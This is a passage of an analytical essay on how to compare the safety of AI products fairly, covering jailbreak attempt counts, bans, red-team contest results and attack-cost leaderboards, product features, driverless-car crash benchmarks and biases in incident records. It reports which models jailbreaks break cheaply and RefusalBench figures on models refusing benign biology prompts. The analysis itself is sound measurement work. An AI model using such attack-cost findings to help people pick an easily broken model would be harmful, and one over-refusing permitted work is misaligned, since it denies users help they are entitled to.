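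Adam Gleave, who heads the research nonprofit FAR.AI, considers bans weak for now because new accounts are so easy to buy. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, he suggests a minimum deposit, so that banned users would have to pay each time they returned. Identity checks might also make returning harder. Anthropic began them for some users in April 2026, according to da Costa's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*, but Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* gives no figures on whether jailbreak attempts fell.

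The evidence is thinnest for reputation. Products do differ in ways that attackers could learn about. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four models and estimated what it would cost to find one that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. The estimate for Grok 4.5 was $24 in the cheapest area. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found no such attack and put the likely cost above $14,000. FAR.AI argues that people refused by one model will probably try others until they find a weak one. That seems plausible, but FAR.AI did not measure which models attackers choose.

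Developers often can't tell why attackers chose their model over another. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes operators, probably in China, who got around OpenAI's block on the country to use ChatGPT, although they could have used Chinese models. OpenAI wrote that it could not determine why they chose ChatGPT.

### Three answers from the same counts

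In an invented example, products A and B have a million users each. Over one month, their developers record the following:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak attempts | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Successful attempts | 100 | 500 |
| Successes per 100 attempts | 10 | 5 |
| Successes per million users | 100 | 500 |

B looks twice as safe as A per attempt and five times worse per user. Judging B's safeguards and enforcement together requires an estimate of what would have happened if B's users had been on A, which neither figure provides.

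Suppose only 3,000 of B's 10,000 attempts would have occurred under A's enforcement. The other 7,000 came from people whom A would have banned after their first try, or who would not have tried at all. At A's success rate of 10%, the 3,000 attempts would have led to 300 incidents. B had 500, so it is about 1.7 times worse than A for the demand it faces. The 1.7 is an observed-to-expected ratio, like the ones for English hospitals.

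The fivefold difference per user is a product of three factors:

*5 = 3 (demand) × 3.33 (enforcement) × 0.5 (success per attempt)*

Under the same enforcement, B's users would make 3,000 jailbreak attempts, compared with 1,000 by A's users. B's laxer enforcement raises its total to 10,000, but each attempt is half as likely to succeed on B as on A. B is not responsible for the higher demand. After adjusting for it, the combined effect of B's enforcement and success rate is 1.7 times as many successful jailbreaks as on A.

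The result depends heavily on the figure of 3,000:

| B's attempts that would have occurred under A's enforcement | Expected successes at A's rate | B's observed-to-expected ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 5.0 |
| 3,000 | 300 | 1.7 |
| 5,000 | 500 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.5 |

The top row gives the same answer as comparing rates per user, which means assuming that both products face equal demand. The bottom row gives the same answer as comparing rates per attempt, which means assuming that A's enforcement would have prevented none of B's attempts. The break-even point is B's successes divided by A's success rate, which here is 5,000. An analyst who can show that the true number is well below 5,000 can conclude that B is worse without knowing by how much.

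The calculation also assumes that A's 10% success rate would apply to B's more persistent attackers, which is reasonable if they are about as skilled as A's. A's enforcement probably drives away casual attackers first and leaves the determined ones, much as removing catheters from healthier patients leaves the sicker ones in the count. B's success rate may be lower only because many of its attackers aren't trying very hard, so the two rates don't show that B's filters are twice as good.

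Retries also complicate the rate per attempt. Suppose 100 people attack each product and everyone keeps going until they succeed. If each try has a 10% chance of success on A and a 5% chance on B, A will record about 1,000 attempts and B about 2,000. B looks twice as safe per attempt, even though all 100 people succeed on both products. If A instead cuts people off after 5 tries and B after 50, a determined person has a 41% chance of getting through on A (1 − 0.9⁵) and a 92% chance on B (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). These figures assume that tries are independent and equally likely to succeed, but in practice some requests will never succeed, however often someone repeats them.

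### Estimating the missing number

Usually nobody knows how many of B's attempts would have occurred under A's enforcement, because enforcement reports count banned accounts and exposed operations, not the attempts that bans prevented. But there are ways to get closer to an estimate.

One approach is to study a change in enforcement. Suppose B adopts A's rules on bans, and its attempts fall from 10,000 a month to 2,700. Over the same period, attempts on A, where nothing has changed, fall from 1,000 to 900. If B would have had the same 10% decline under its old rules, it would have seen 9,000 attempts, so the new rules cut attempts to 30% of that number. Applying that share to the original 10,000 gives an estimate of 3,000 attempts a month on B under A's rules before the decline.

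The method can easily go wrong. Developers tend to tighten their rules when attacks surge, and surges often subside anyway. People who leave B may move to A, which would hide part of A's own decline and make the new rules look more effective than they were. Some may return to B and attack more discreetly, so its classifiers miss them. A developer could avoid the problem of surges by introducing the rules in different countries on randomly chosen dates. Comparing countries would then show the effect of the rules, provided few people use a foreign account to escape them.

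Attacks that reach many products at once could also help separate demand from enforcement. When a new method becomes public, people may try it everywhere within a day or two, before any developer has had time to ban them. If A receives 200 extra attempts on the first day and B receives 600, B probably faces about three times the demand, which again gives 3,000 when applied to A's usual 1,000. If A's attempts then return to normal within a week while B's stay high for a month, that suggests a difference in enforcement. However, the first-day ratio probably overstates the demand outside B's control, because B's reputation or easy sign-up may already have attracted the people behind some of those 600 attempts.

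Developers could also track the same attackers across products, as researchers tracked Medicare patients who moved. This is sometimes possible. For example, OpenAI linked people it had banned the year before to an influence operation that Anthropic had exposed. A few such matches are only anecdotes, but a shared record of them might show how often the same group tries each product and how soon it gives up.

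### What standard attack tests measure

Most published comparisons of safeguards come from tests in which researchers, or people they recruit, deliberately attack models. These tests usually report an attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that this name is misleading. The rate is generally the share of harmful goals that the attackers achieved, and studies allow different numbers of tries per goal. They found a published comparison that scored one method on 392 responses per request and another on a single response. A request with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

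Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities and measure them accurately. Accurate measurement is difficult because another program often classifies attacks as successful or not. In their example, attacks succeed 50% of the time on each of two systems, and the program is 80% accurate on both. The measured rates are still 46% and 60%, because the program makes a different mix of false positives and false negatives on each system.

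The choice of requests matters too. A check of ten prompts that a published study had treated as violations of OpenAI's policy on political activities found only one clear violation. A developer's logs can be mislabeled in the same way. If a classifier counts innocent questions as jailbreak attempts, it inflates the number of attempts, which can make the product look safer per attempt.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by a company that specialises in them, avoids the confusion over tries by stating the chance of a break within one attempt. Its benchmarks for chemical and biological weapons cover 54 models each. These are the figures for three models whose reports appeared in November 2026:

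| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Gray Swan also runs public contests with cash prizes. In one held from 16 to 27 November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and achieved 157,308 breaks, or 2.8% per attempt. Rates ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Only 1,179 participants achieved a break, so the rate per attempt depends a lot on who is attacking. Gray Swan (2025) reported 62,000 breaks in 1.8 million attempts, or 3.4%, for a contest in spring 2025. The two contests tested different models and had different participants, so the drop to 2.8% doesn't show that models improved.

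Such tests fix the number and type of attempts that count towards a score, or at least give every model the same kind of attacker. An engineer comparing safeguards needs this because it removes the difference between A's determined attackers and B's casual ones. For the same reason, the tests don't measure deterrence or the effect of bans. Contestants don't know which model they are attacking, so they can't choose one for its reputation, and the prizes encourage them to keep trying.

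Differences in the number of real attempts could outweigh the differences in the table. Gemini 4 Neon's rate for chemical misuse is about four times GPT-6.2 Astra's. If real attackers succeeded at these rates, a product built on Astra that attracted four times as many attempts as one built on Neon would suffer about as many breaks. The Centre for the Governance of AI's report *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is still no agreed way to compare safeguards across models and deployments.

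### When being attacked more is a fair excuse

If a product's users and successful jailbreaks both double, its rate of successes per user stays the same. A developer that objects that this rate is unfair to popular products because they are attacked more therefore has to show that attempts rise faster than the number of users, and for reasons unrelated to its enforcement.

A developer may face more jailbreak attempts because attackers want the most capable model. Anthropic released a new model while the Chinese laboratory MiniMax was copying Claude's answers on a large scale. Anthropic reports that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours, apparently because it wanted better answers rather than weaker enforcement. People looking for help with malware might choose models the same way, but this is only a guess, because copying differs from jailbreaking.

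The objection holds if the extra attempts would also have occurred under A's enforcement, but not if people come to B because it seldom bans anyone. In the invented example, B deserves its ratio of 0.5 if all 10,000 of its attempts would have occurred under A's enforcement. The timing of the attempts offers some evidence. If they jump when B releases a better model and its enforcement stays the same, B's developer has a good case. A jump just after A tightens its rules suggests that B is receiving the people A turned away. B's developer should provide this evidence from its logs.

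Even if B has a good excuse for its record, a regulator who wants to know how much harm followed from B's release should include the attacks that its capability attracted, because the developer chose to offer that capability. Deterrence also counts for less if it only moves people to other products. Suppose A's rules would have turned away 7,000 of B's attempts, but the same people made those attempts on a third product, where 10% succeed. That would be 700 successful attempts, more than the total on B. To find out whether bans prevent harm, a regulator has to count incidents across every product those people can reach.

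## Product features, access rules and limits on use

Besides bans, products differ in what they remember, which characters they play, what they tell parents and who can use them. These features are part of the product, and developers add some and leave out others for safety reasons. Comparing two products "at equal features", for example by looking only at users who have memory switched off, may suit an engineer, but someone choosing between the products needs to know how each behaves as its developer ships it.

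### Features that can prevent or cause harm

Memory carries information from one conversation to the next. A chatbot that remembers a user's suicidal thoughts from last week may respond better to a vague message today, but one that remembers a delusion may build on it. OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that parents would be able to turn memory off for their teenagers. Suppose chatbot A has memory on by default, chatbot B has no memory, and 90% of A's users keep the default. Comparing only people who use the chatbots without memory excludes that 90%. The other 10% turned memory off themselves, so they may be unusually wary, and the comparison now has a selection problem as well.

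A companion persona is a character, often a friend or romantic partner, that a chatbot plays. It might comfort a lonely person or make them dependent. If only the first of two products offers a romantic partner, the second has no comparable users. A regression will still produce an estimate, but only by extrapolating from people who use the chatbot in other ways. Restricting the comparison to ordinary assistant conversations avoids the extrapolation but leaves out what may be the riskiest part of the first product. The second developer then gets no credit for leaving out romantic characters, which it may have done because of that risk.

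ChatGPT shows break reminders during long sessions, so people who see one have already been talking for a long time and will probably come to harm more often than people who don't, even if the reminders help. If an analyst dropped every session with a reminder to compare ChatGPT with a product that has none, only ChatGPT's shorter sessions would remain, which could make it look safer than it is.

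The effect of parental controls depends partly on how many families use them. OpenAI's version links a parent's account to that of a teenager aged 13 or over. The chatbot then follows age-appropriate rules by default, and the parent gets a notification if the system detects acute distress. Suppose such controls halve the risk for any teenager with a linked account. Product A hides the option in a menu, and 10% of its teenagers have linked accounts. Product B invites a parent whenever a teenager signs up, and 60% have them. The controls then reduce harm among all teenagers by 5% on A and 30% on B. A comparison of only the teenagers with linked accounts would show no difference between the products, because B's advantage comes entirely from its invitation.

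Rerouting moves a sensitive conversation to a different model. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it would soon send some conversations with signs of acute distress to a slower reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. Its tests had found that reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently. The next table shows, with invented numbers, how rerouting could mislead an analyst. A and B use the same fast model, on which a harmful event follows 1% of distressed conversations and 0.01% of calm ones. On the reasoning model, the rate for distressed conversations is 0.4%.

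| | A, with rerouting | B, without |
|---|---|---|
| Calm conversations, fast model | 90,000 | 90,000 |
| Distressed conversations, fast model | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Distressed conversations, reasoning model | 8,000 | 0 |
| Harmful events | 61 | 109 |

Rerouting prevents 48 harmful events, but an analyst who leaves out the rerouted conversations and adjusts for distress will find no difference between the products. Leaving them out without adjusting for distress is also misleading, because A's fast model has 3.2 harmful events per 10,000 conversations and B's has 10.9, although they are the same model. Within A, the reasoning model looks about 13 times as dangerous as the fast one because it receives only conversations with people in distress.

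### The model or the whole product

An output filter is a separate program that checks a reply before the user sees it. Suppose product A's model writes 100 dangerous replies per million and its filter stops 90% of them, while product B's model writes 30 per million and has no filter. Users see 10 dangerous replies per million on A and 30 on B, so A is the safer product even though its model writes more than three times as many dangerous replies.

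A parent should use the second comparison. The first is more useful to a company that plans to download a model and run it behind its own filter. That company would also want to know how well the available filters work, since they can block harmless text. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has compared filters separately, reporting the share of unsafe content each one catches and the share of safe content it lets through.

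An outsider often can't tell which part of a product refused a request. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and Jovanović, 2026) tested 19 leading models with identical biology prompts. The 141 prompts came in sets of three that kept the task the same and varied only the risk, from benign to borderline to dual-use (useful for both research and harm). Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. The provider was the strongest predictor of refusal. A conference abstract of *RefusalBench* reports that the odds of refusal were about 21 times higher through Anthropic's service, though the uncertainty is wide, from about 6 to 78 times in the more cautious analysis.

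Weidener and colleagues think this effect comes from how users reach the model, not from the trained network. Their evidence is that 99.8% of Anthropic's refusals fell under the same reason code, as they would if the service returned one of a few standard messages. This is suggestive, but developers can also train a model to refuse uniformly. The distinction matters for explaining changes between versions. On the study's measure, Claude Opus 4.7 was 65% worse than its predecessors at telling risky prompts from harmless ones. If a filter caused the decline, Anthropic could reverse it without retraining the model.

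Reporting results for both the model and the product would help. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, published by FAR.AI, calls on companies to report safety tests from before and after they add safeguards. It compares some older models on their knowledge of dangerous chemistry and their willingness to help with dangerous requests. GPT-4o and o1 would have seemed equally risky on a test of knowledge alone, because both answered 70–75% of the questions correctly. But GPT-4o complied with 50% of the dangerous requests and o1 with less than 15%.

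In the Safety Index that Artificial Analysis launched on 1 December 2026, safeguards outside the model can affect the scores of proprietary models but not those of open-weight models, which anyone can download. According to *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index combines five evaluations into a score that rewards refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and gives the refusals more weight. The company tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, so blocks by the surrounding service can contribute to the result. It runs open-weight models on its own machines without safety classifiers, so only the model itself can refuse.

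This could change which model ranks as safer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an open model refuses 80% of harmful requests, a proprietary model refuses 70%, and the same filter would catch three quarters of the harmful requests that either model lets through.

| What the test includes | Open model | Proprietary model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither with a filter | 80% | 70% |
| Both with a filter | 95% | 92.5% |
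| Filter on the proprietary model only | 80% | 92.5% |

The open model does better in the first two comparisons and worse in the third, which matches the index's method. The method suits its stated purpose of simulating what a motivated attacker could do, because an attacker can run an open model without any filter. The second row is the relevant comparison for a hospital that always runs the open model behind a filter.

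Even for a proprietary model, testing the developer's programming interface may miss features that exist only in the consumer app, such as parental controls and break reminders. A parent who relied on the index to choose an app would not see the effect of those features.

### Who gets in

Developers also influence harm before anyone sends a message, because age limits, advertising and prices help determine a product's case mix.

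In this hypothetical example, one companion app advertises to lonely teenagers and a rival advertises mainly to adults. All the figures are invented and cover six months.

| | Companion app | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Teenage users | 60,000 | 10,000 |
| Adult users | 40,000 | 90,000 |
| Teenagers harmed per 10,000 | 30 | 25 |
| Adults harmed per 10,000 | 5 | 5 |
| People harmed in total | 200 | 70 |

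The companion app harms almost three times as many people as its rival. If its users had been harmed at the rival's rates for their age groups, there would have been 170 cases, so the app's observed-to-expected ratio is only 1.18. The app has 130 more cases than the rival, 30 because its teenage users are harmed at a higher rate and 100 because it has more of them.

A mother whose son is choosing between the apps needs the age-adjusted comparison. She should also want it adjusted for how lonely users were before they signed up. The app's teenage users are probably lonelier than the rival's, which might explain all 30 cases that remain after adjusting for age.

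A regulator who asks how much harm followed from the decision to advertise to teenagers should not adjust for age. But the 100 cases don't measure that harm, because they come from a comparison with the rival's audience. Suppose the advertising brought in 50,000 teenagers, of whom 150 came to harm. The regulator needs to know what those teenagers would have done without the advertising.

| What the 50,000 would have done otherwise | Number harmed anyway | Cases the advertising caused |
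|---|---|---|
| Used the rival | 125 | 25 |
| Used neither, with a risk of 12 per 10,000 | 60 | 90 |
| Used neither, with a risk of 35 per 10,000 | 175 | −25 |

In the last row, the advertising prevents harm, which could happen if the app relieves loneliness that would otherwise have become dangerous. Nobody can rule this out from the app's records, because they don't include teenagers who never joined. The developer could run the campaign in randomly chosen cities, and researchers could then compare harm among all teenagers in the cities with and without it. Counting only users would hide most of the effect. If a campaign doubles the number of users and changes nothing else, the number of people harmed doubles but harm per user stays the same.

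Age limits also complicate the comparison, because they affect the ages people report. Suppose one product admits teenagers and another requires users to be 18. On both, 25 in every 10,000 teenagers and 5 in every 10,000 adults come to harm. The stricter product has 100,000 registered adults, but 10,000 of them are teenagers who lied about their age. Its rate among registered adults is therefore 7 per 10,000, compared with 5 on the product where teenagers can give their real age. Adjusting for registered age makes the stricter product look 40% worse for adults. If the age limit also turned away 40,000 other teenagers, a comparison among users would not count any harm this prevented.

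Price also affects who uses an app. A teenager without a bank card may be unable to subscribe, so a paid app tends to have older and richer users than a free one. Raising the price could therefore lower an app's incident rate without improving its replies. Adjusting for age and income at sign-up removes this advantage. That is right for the mother, but a regulator studying free access for minors would want to keep it in the comparison.

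### Roads that companies choose for their cars

Driverless cars are the best precedent, because their operators also choose the conditions their systems face. They decide which cities, roads and weather the cars will handle, and engineers call these limits the operational design domain. In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, a driverless taxi company, count nearly 20 studies from the past decade that compare such cars with a benchmark, usually human drivers.

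During early testing in San Francisco, one operator's cars drove in areas where human crash rates were below the county average. After the commercial launch, passengers took the cars into denser districts, and the expected human crash rate for their routes rose to more than 30% above the average. If the cars had been as safe as human drivers throughout, a comparison with the county average would have made them look better than humans during testing and more than 30% worse after the launch.

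*RAVE checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) gives 15 recommendations from researchers in industry, insurance and universities. It recommends that analysts identify what affects crash risk, check how much self-driving cars and human drivers differ on it, and correct for the difference. For example, if the self-driving cars never use freeways, analysts can leave freeways out of the human data. If the cars use freeways only a little, analysts can weight the human crash rates to match the cars' mix of roads, or compare each type of road separately.

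Driver-assistance systems help with steering and braking while a human stays responsible. A familiar criticism of their published crash rates is that people use them mostly on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile than on city streets. Suppose there is 1 crash per million miles on motorways and 3 on other roads, whether or not the system is on. If 90% of assisted miles but only 30% of unassisted miles are on motorways, the overall rates are 1.2 crashes per million assisted miles and 2.4 per million unassisted miles. The system appears to halve the crash rate even though it has no effect. Matching on road type removes this error, but drivers may also switch the system off when traffic gets difficult, which would make even the assisted motorway miles easier than average.

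Road type is a confounder in that example, but driver inattention may be a mediator. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, notes that supervising an assistance system is monotonous and can wear down people's attention. If the system makes drivers inattentive, comparing only attentive drivers would leave out one of its main dangers.

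### What the Waymo comparison establishes

Waymo publishes the most extensive comparison. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The rates below are crashes per million miles.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

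The benchmark uses human crashes on surface streets in the counties where Waymo operates, weighted towards the areas where its cars drive most. It also allows for injury crashes that people don't report to the police. The human benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco but 1.95 in Phoenix, so using a single national figure could make the cars look much safer or more dangerous than they are.

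These are the company's own calculations, but IIHS found similar results in a separate study. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same places. For all crashes serious enough that a person would normally report them to the police, the reduction was 68%. It ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, but the sample was small. IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because only Waymo discloses its driverless mileage.

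The results are strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers in the same areas. They don't show how the cars would perform in snow, because Waymo's cities get almost none. The benchmark also doesn't account for time of day, since the public data on human mileage are annual averages. Late-night driving is riskier, so if Waymo does more of it than other drivers do, the comparison probably understates its advantage. Lin and colleagues say more generally that studies of this kind can't establish conclusions beyond the conditions they matched, and that the claim should include those conditions.

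Matching on conditions can also be over-adjustment. A passenger might otherwise drive 10 miles on a freeway, where we'll suppose human drivers have 1 injury crash per million miles. A taxi that avoids freeways takes her 12 miles through the streets instead. At Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, a million such trips would lead to about 8 injury crashes, compared with 10 if people drove themselves. That is a 20% reduction. The matched figure of 82% compares the taxi with a human driving through the same streets, which she would not have done. Road type is a mediator for this passenger because choosing the taxi changed the road.

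Limits on what a chatbot will discuss have a similar effect. Comparing products after adjusting for subject shows how well each handles the questions it accepts, but not what users do when it declines. If a chatbot won't discuss relationships, its users may take those questions to a worse chatbot, to a friend or to nobody, and anyone deciding whether to impose such a limit needs to know which of these happens.

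### Sober drivers and empty cars

The choice of human comparator raises the same issue. Waymo compares its cars with all the drivers in an area, including drunk and tired ones. Scanlon and colleagues call this a "status quo" question and distinguish it from questions about what people expect of the technology, such as that a computer should drive at least as well as a good driver. For that expectation, they cite researcher Noah Goodall's benchmark of someone who is "sober, rested, attentive, and cautious". That standard is demanding and useful, but if driverless taxis replace some drunk drivers, a comparison with sober ones leaves out the benefit of replacing them.

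Empty cars are harder to classify. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found that somebody was injured in 65.6% of fairly serious crashes for human-driven vehicles and 28.1% for driverless ones, a gap of 37.5 percentage points. Among driverless cars with a passenger, the share was 43.8%, which narrows the gap to 21.8 points. Jang calls occupancy a confound and concludes that it accounts for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity.

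That label fits a question about how violent the crashes are, because an empty seat can't be injured however hard the impact, but not a question about how many people get hurt when driverless taxis replace ordinary cars. Unlike cars with human drivers, driverless cars are often empty, and this is one of the ways the technology reduces injuries, so adjusting for it removes a real benefit. Jang points out that the adjustment may also introduce a selection problem, because cars carrying passengers may differ from empty ones in route, time and speed. The estimate is also based on only 167 driverless crashes, 80 of them with passengers.

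Critics of Waymo's figures still have a reasonable worry, because the denominator includes miles driven without passengers. Dividing by only the miles with passengers addresses this better than adjusting for occupancy. If half of Waymo's miles were empty, which is only an assumption, its 0.67 injury crashes per million miles would become 1.34 per million miles with a passenger. That would still be 64% below the human benchmark, and it would include crashes in which an empty car on its way to a pickup hurt someone. Airbag deployments offer another check, because Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Crashes in which they deploy are 95% less common than in the benchmark.

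## Incident records filtered by detection and reporting

A comparison of chatbots probably needs a larger allowance for unreported harm than Waymo's benchmark does, because a harmful conversation often leaves no trace outside the developer's logs. It enters an incident record only if somebody or something detects it, perhaps a classifier, the user, a relative or a journalist. The developer influences how often people come to harm through the chatbot's design, and it influences how much of that harm reaches the record by choosing how sensitive the classifier is, where the report button goes and what to publish.

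Inclusion in the record is therefore a collider, and an analyst who looks only at recorded conversations has selected on it before running any regression.

### Two detectors and one rate of harm

In an invented example, products A and B each handle a million conversations, of which 1 in 1,000 is harmful. A's classifier flags 80% of the harmful conversations and 1% of the harmless ones, while B's flags 20% and 0.1%. Staff then review every flagged conversation and confirm the true incidents.

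| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful and flagged | 800 | 200 |
| Harmless but flagged | 9,990 | 999 |
| Share of flagged conversations that are harmful | 7.4% | 16.7% |
| Harmful conversations per 10,000 unflagged | 2 | 8 |

Counting confirmed incidents and comparing flagged conversations both lead to false conclusions. The first makes A look four times worse than B, while the second makes B look more than twice as bad as A.

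The count of incidents is wrong because of measurement error, since B's classifier misses 800 harmful conversations and A's misses 200. The comparison of flagged conversations is wrong because of collider bias. A conversation can be flagged because it was harmful or because the classifier is easily set off. A's classifier is easily set off, so its flags are weaker evidence of harm. As with other over-adjustment, more data would not help. *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO* (2026) discusses collider bias in the lists of sources that AI search engines display, and points out that extracting the data more accurately doesn't help either.

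B's low figure is realistic. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that an AI grader checking transaction agents in live use caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns.

### The penalty for looking harder

Hospitals have had this problem with the rate of blood clots after surgery, a common measure of quality. *Evaluation of surveillance bias* (Bilimoria, Chung, Ju and colleagues, 2013) used Medicare claims for 954,926 surgical discharges from 2,786 hospitals. For every 1,000 patients, the quarter of hospitals that scanned least for clots did 32 scans and recorded 5.0 clots, while the quarter that scanned most did 167 scans and recorded 13.5 clots, after adjustment for risk.

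Some of that gap could exist because clots lead to scans, since doctors scan patients who have symptoms. But hospitals that scored highest on size and accreditation also recorded more clots than the lowest-scoring ones (6.4 per 1,000 against 4.8), even though they gave preventive treatment slightly more reliably. Sicker patients may explain part of this difference, but it is consistent with better hospitals checking for clots more thoroughly.

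Intensive searching also changes what counts as a case. *Timing of pharmacological thromboprophylaxis in severe traumatic brain injury*, a review, found clots in 5.5% of patients when doctors scanned only for clinical reasons, 15.1% with one routine scan and 20.7% with two scans a week. The last two figures each come from a single group of patients. Routine scanning did not reduce the number of clots reaching the lungs, so some of the extra cases may matter little. A very sensitive classifier for chatbot incidents might similarly fill the record with mild ones.

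A 2025 AI case shows how badly outsiders can misread such figures. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US clearinghouse, receives companies' reports of suspected child sexual abuse material. Its form has a single box marked "Generative AI". According to Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, companies ticked it on 485,000 reports in the first half of 2025, including 380,000 from Amazon and 75,000 from OpenAI. Amazon had been scanning its model training data with a deliberately over-inclusive threshold, and said that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. News coverage described the reports as a flood of AI-generated abuse images.

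Amazon had five times as many reports as OpenAI because it was checking its training data. For the whole year, NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* gives 1.5 million reports with a link to generative AI, more than 1.1 million of them from Amazon's AI services. Of the rest, more than 182,000 involved offenders possessing, generating or trying to generate child sexual abuse material with AI. That figure combines successful misuse with attempts.

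### Users who stayed and users who gave feedback

A developer that surveys its current users misses everyone who left. *Bell Correlations and Selection Bias* (2026), a paper on quantum physics, illustrates this survivorship bias with the damage on Second World War bombers that returned from missions, and classifies it as a kind of collider bias.

Suppose products A and B each start with 10,000 users and harm 100 of them. Six months later, 60% of unharmed users remain on both products. Half of A's harmed users have left, but B has made its harmed users dependent, and 90% of them remain. A survey of current users finds harm among 0.8% on A and 1.5% on B, although the true figure is 1% for both. Such surveys understate harm that drives people away and overstate harm that comes with dependence. An analyst who doesn't know which kind is more common on each product can't tell which product the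 comparison favors. Researchers can avoid this bias by following everyone who started, but only if they can reach the people who left.

Whether a user rates a conversation depends on how they reacted to it and how the product asked for feedback. If users mostly leave ratings when something goes wrong, rated conversations will overstate the rate of harm on every product. The ratio between two products' rates can still be about right if harm is rare and their users have the same rating habits. Those habits can change over time, as they may have in Anthropic's rated conversations, and they depend partly on the developer. A product that asks for a rating after every reply will collect many from satisfied users, so the harmful share of its rated conversations will fall while the number of complaints rises, much like A's flags.

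The direction of the bias is hard to predict for harms that users welcome. If a chatbot endorses a user's false belief, the user may give it a thumbs up or never think to complain.

### Press reports and successful attacks

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) describes six filters between a harm and a public incident database. Someone must detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, make a record that survives and pass it to someone who reports it. The database must pick up the report, and the incident must fit its definition. Small differences at each filter multiply. If half of one product's incidents pass each filter and 60% of another's do, 1.6% of the first product's incidents and 4.7% of the second's reach the database, a share about three times as large.

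Publicity probably makes famous products look worse than obscure ones. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which examined 1,901 incidents, notes that databases built on media coverage overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. Relying on publicity also makes products that do harm slowly look better. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which drew on 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that growing dependence or subtle persuasion rarely produces a single reportable event. For a famous companion app, these two biases have opposite effects, and the database can't show which is stronger.

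Records of attacks consist mostly of successes. Without the failures, an analyst can't calculate a success rate and may compare the severity of the successes instead. But weak safeguards and skilled attackers both make success more likely. If only skilled attackers succeed against the better-defended product, its recorded attacks will look more sophisticated, and perhaps more damaging, which makes its safeguards look worse than they are. The direction of the bias in the number of successes is uncertain, because attackers who succeed have no reason to tell anyone.

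When the direction of the bias is unknown, an analyst can still calculate how much under-reporting would change the ranking. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) suggests bounds that widen as the assumed share of unreported incidents grows. Suppose A has 300 confirmed incidents and B has 200, with equal use. If each record could be missing up to a quarter of actual incidents, B has at most 267 and A is still worse. If each could be missing up to half, B could have 400 and the ranking is uncertain. The threshold is one third, at which B could have 300.

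### What incident databases could show in 2026

In 2026, several groups tried to get more than raw counts from incident databases. Driverless cars were the best test case, because California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their total miles each year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared those reports with the AI Incident Database, where volunteers submit mainly news articles.

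The monthly incident counts from the two sources were barely correlated (0.123). The database had at most 4 incidents in a month, while the state's records had up to 22. Abraham and colleagues also used each source separately to sort each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion". The phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance.

Late reporting doesn't explain most of the disagreement. Reports reached the database an average of 170 days after the event, but allowing for a lag raised the correlation only to 0.199. Delay still matters when comparing products of different ages. A chatbot that launched three months ago will look safer than an older rival partly because many of its incidents haven't reached the database yet.

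Raw incident counts were flat while the cars drove more, and the rate per million miles gradually fell. Abraham and colleagues interpret this as growth in driving rather than a rise in danger. The downward trend could easily be due to chance (p = 0.274), and the mileage data cover only four years.

They had no such denominator for deepfakes, so they used the popularity of eight software projects as a stand-in for exposure, meaning the amount of use that could lead to harm. They also adjusted for Google searches for "deepfake", to remove the effect of publicity. This may be over-adjustment, because a wave of deepfake fraud makes people search for the word, and holding searches equal would then remove part of a real increase.

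Mengesha and colleagues found that incident databases mixed single events with general problems. They looked for conversations in which a chatbot had encouraged an American user's suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. The AI Incident Database had 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The 12 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms, almost all from two entries that described a general problem instead of a single event. A second database, run by the OECD, an intergovernmental body, gathers news stories automatically. Its matches rose from 8 to 77, but after the researchers removed duplicates and general stories, only 1 individual case remained for 2024 and 3 for 2025.

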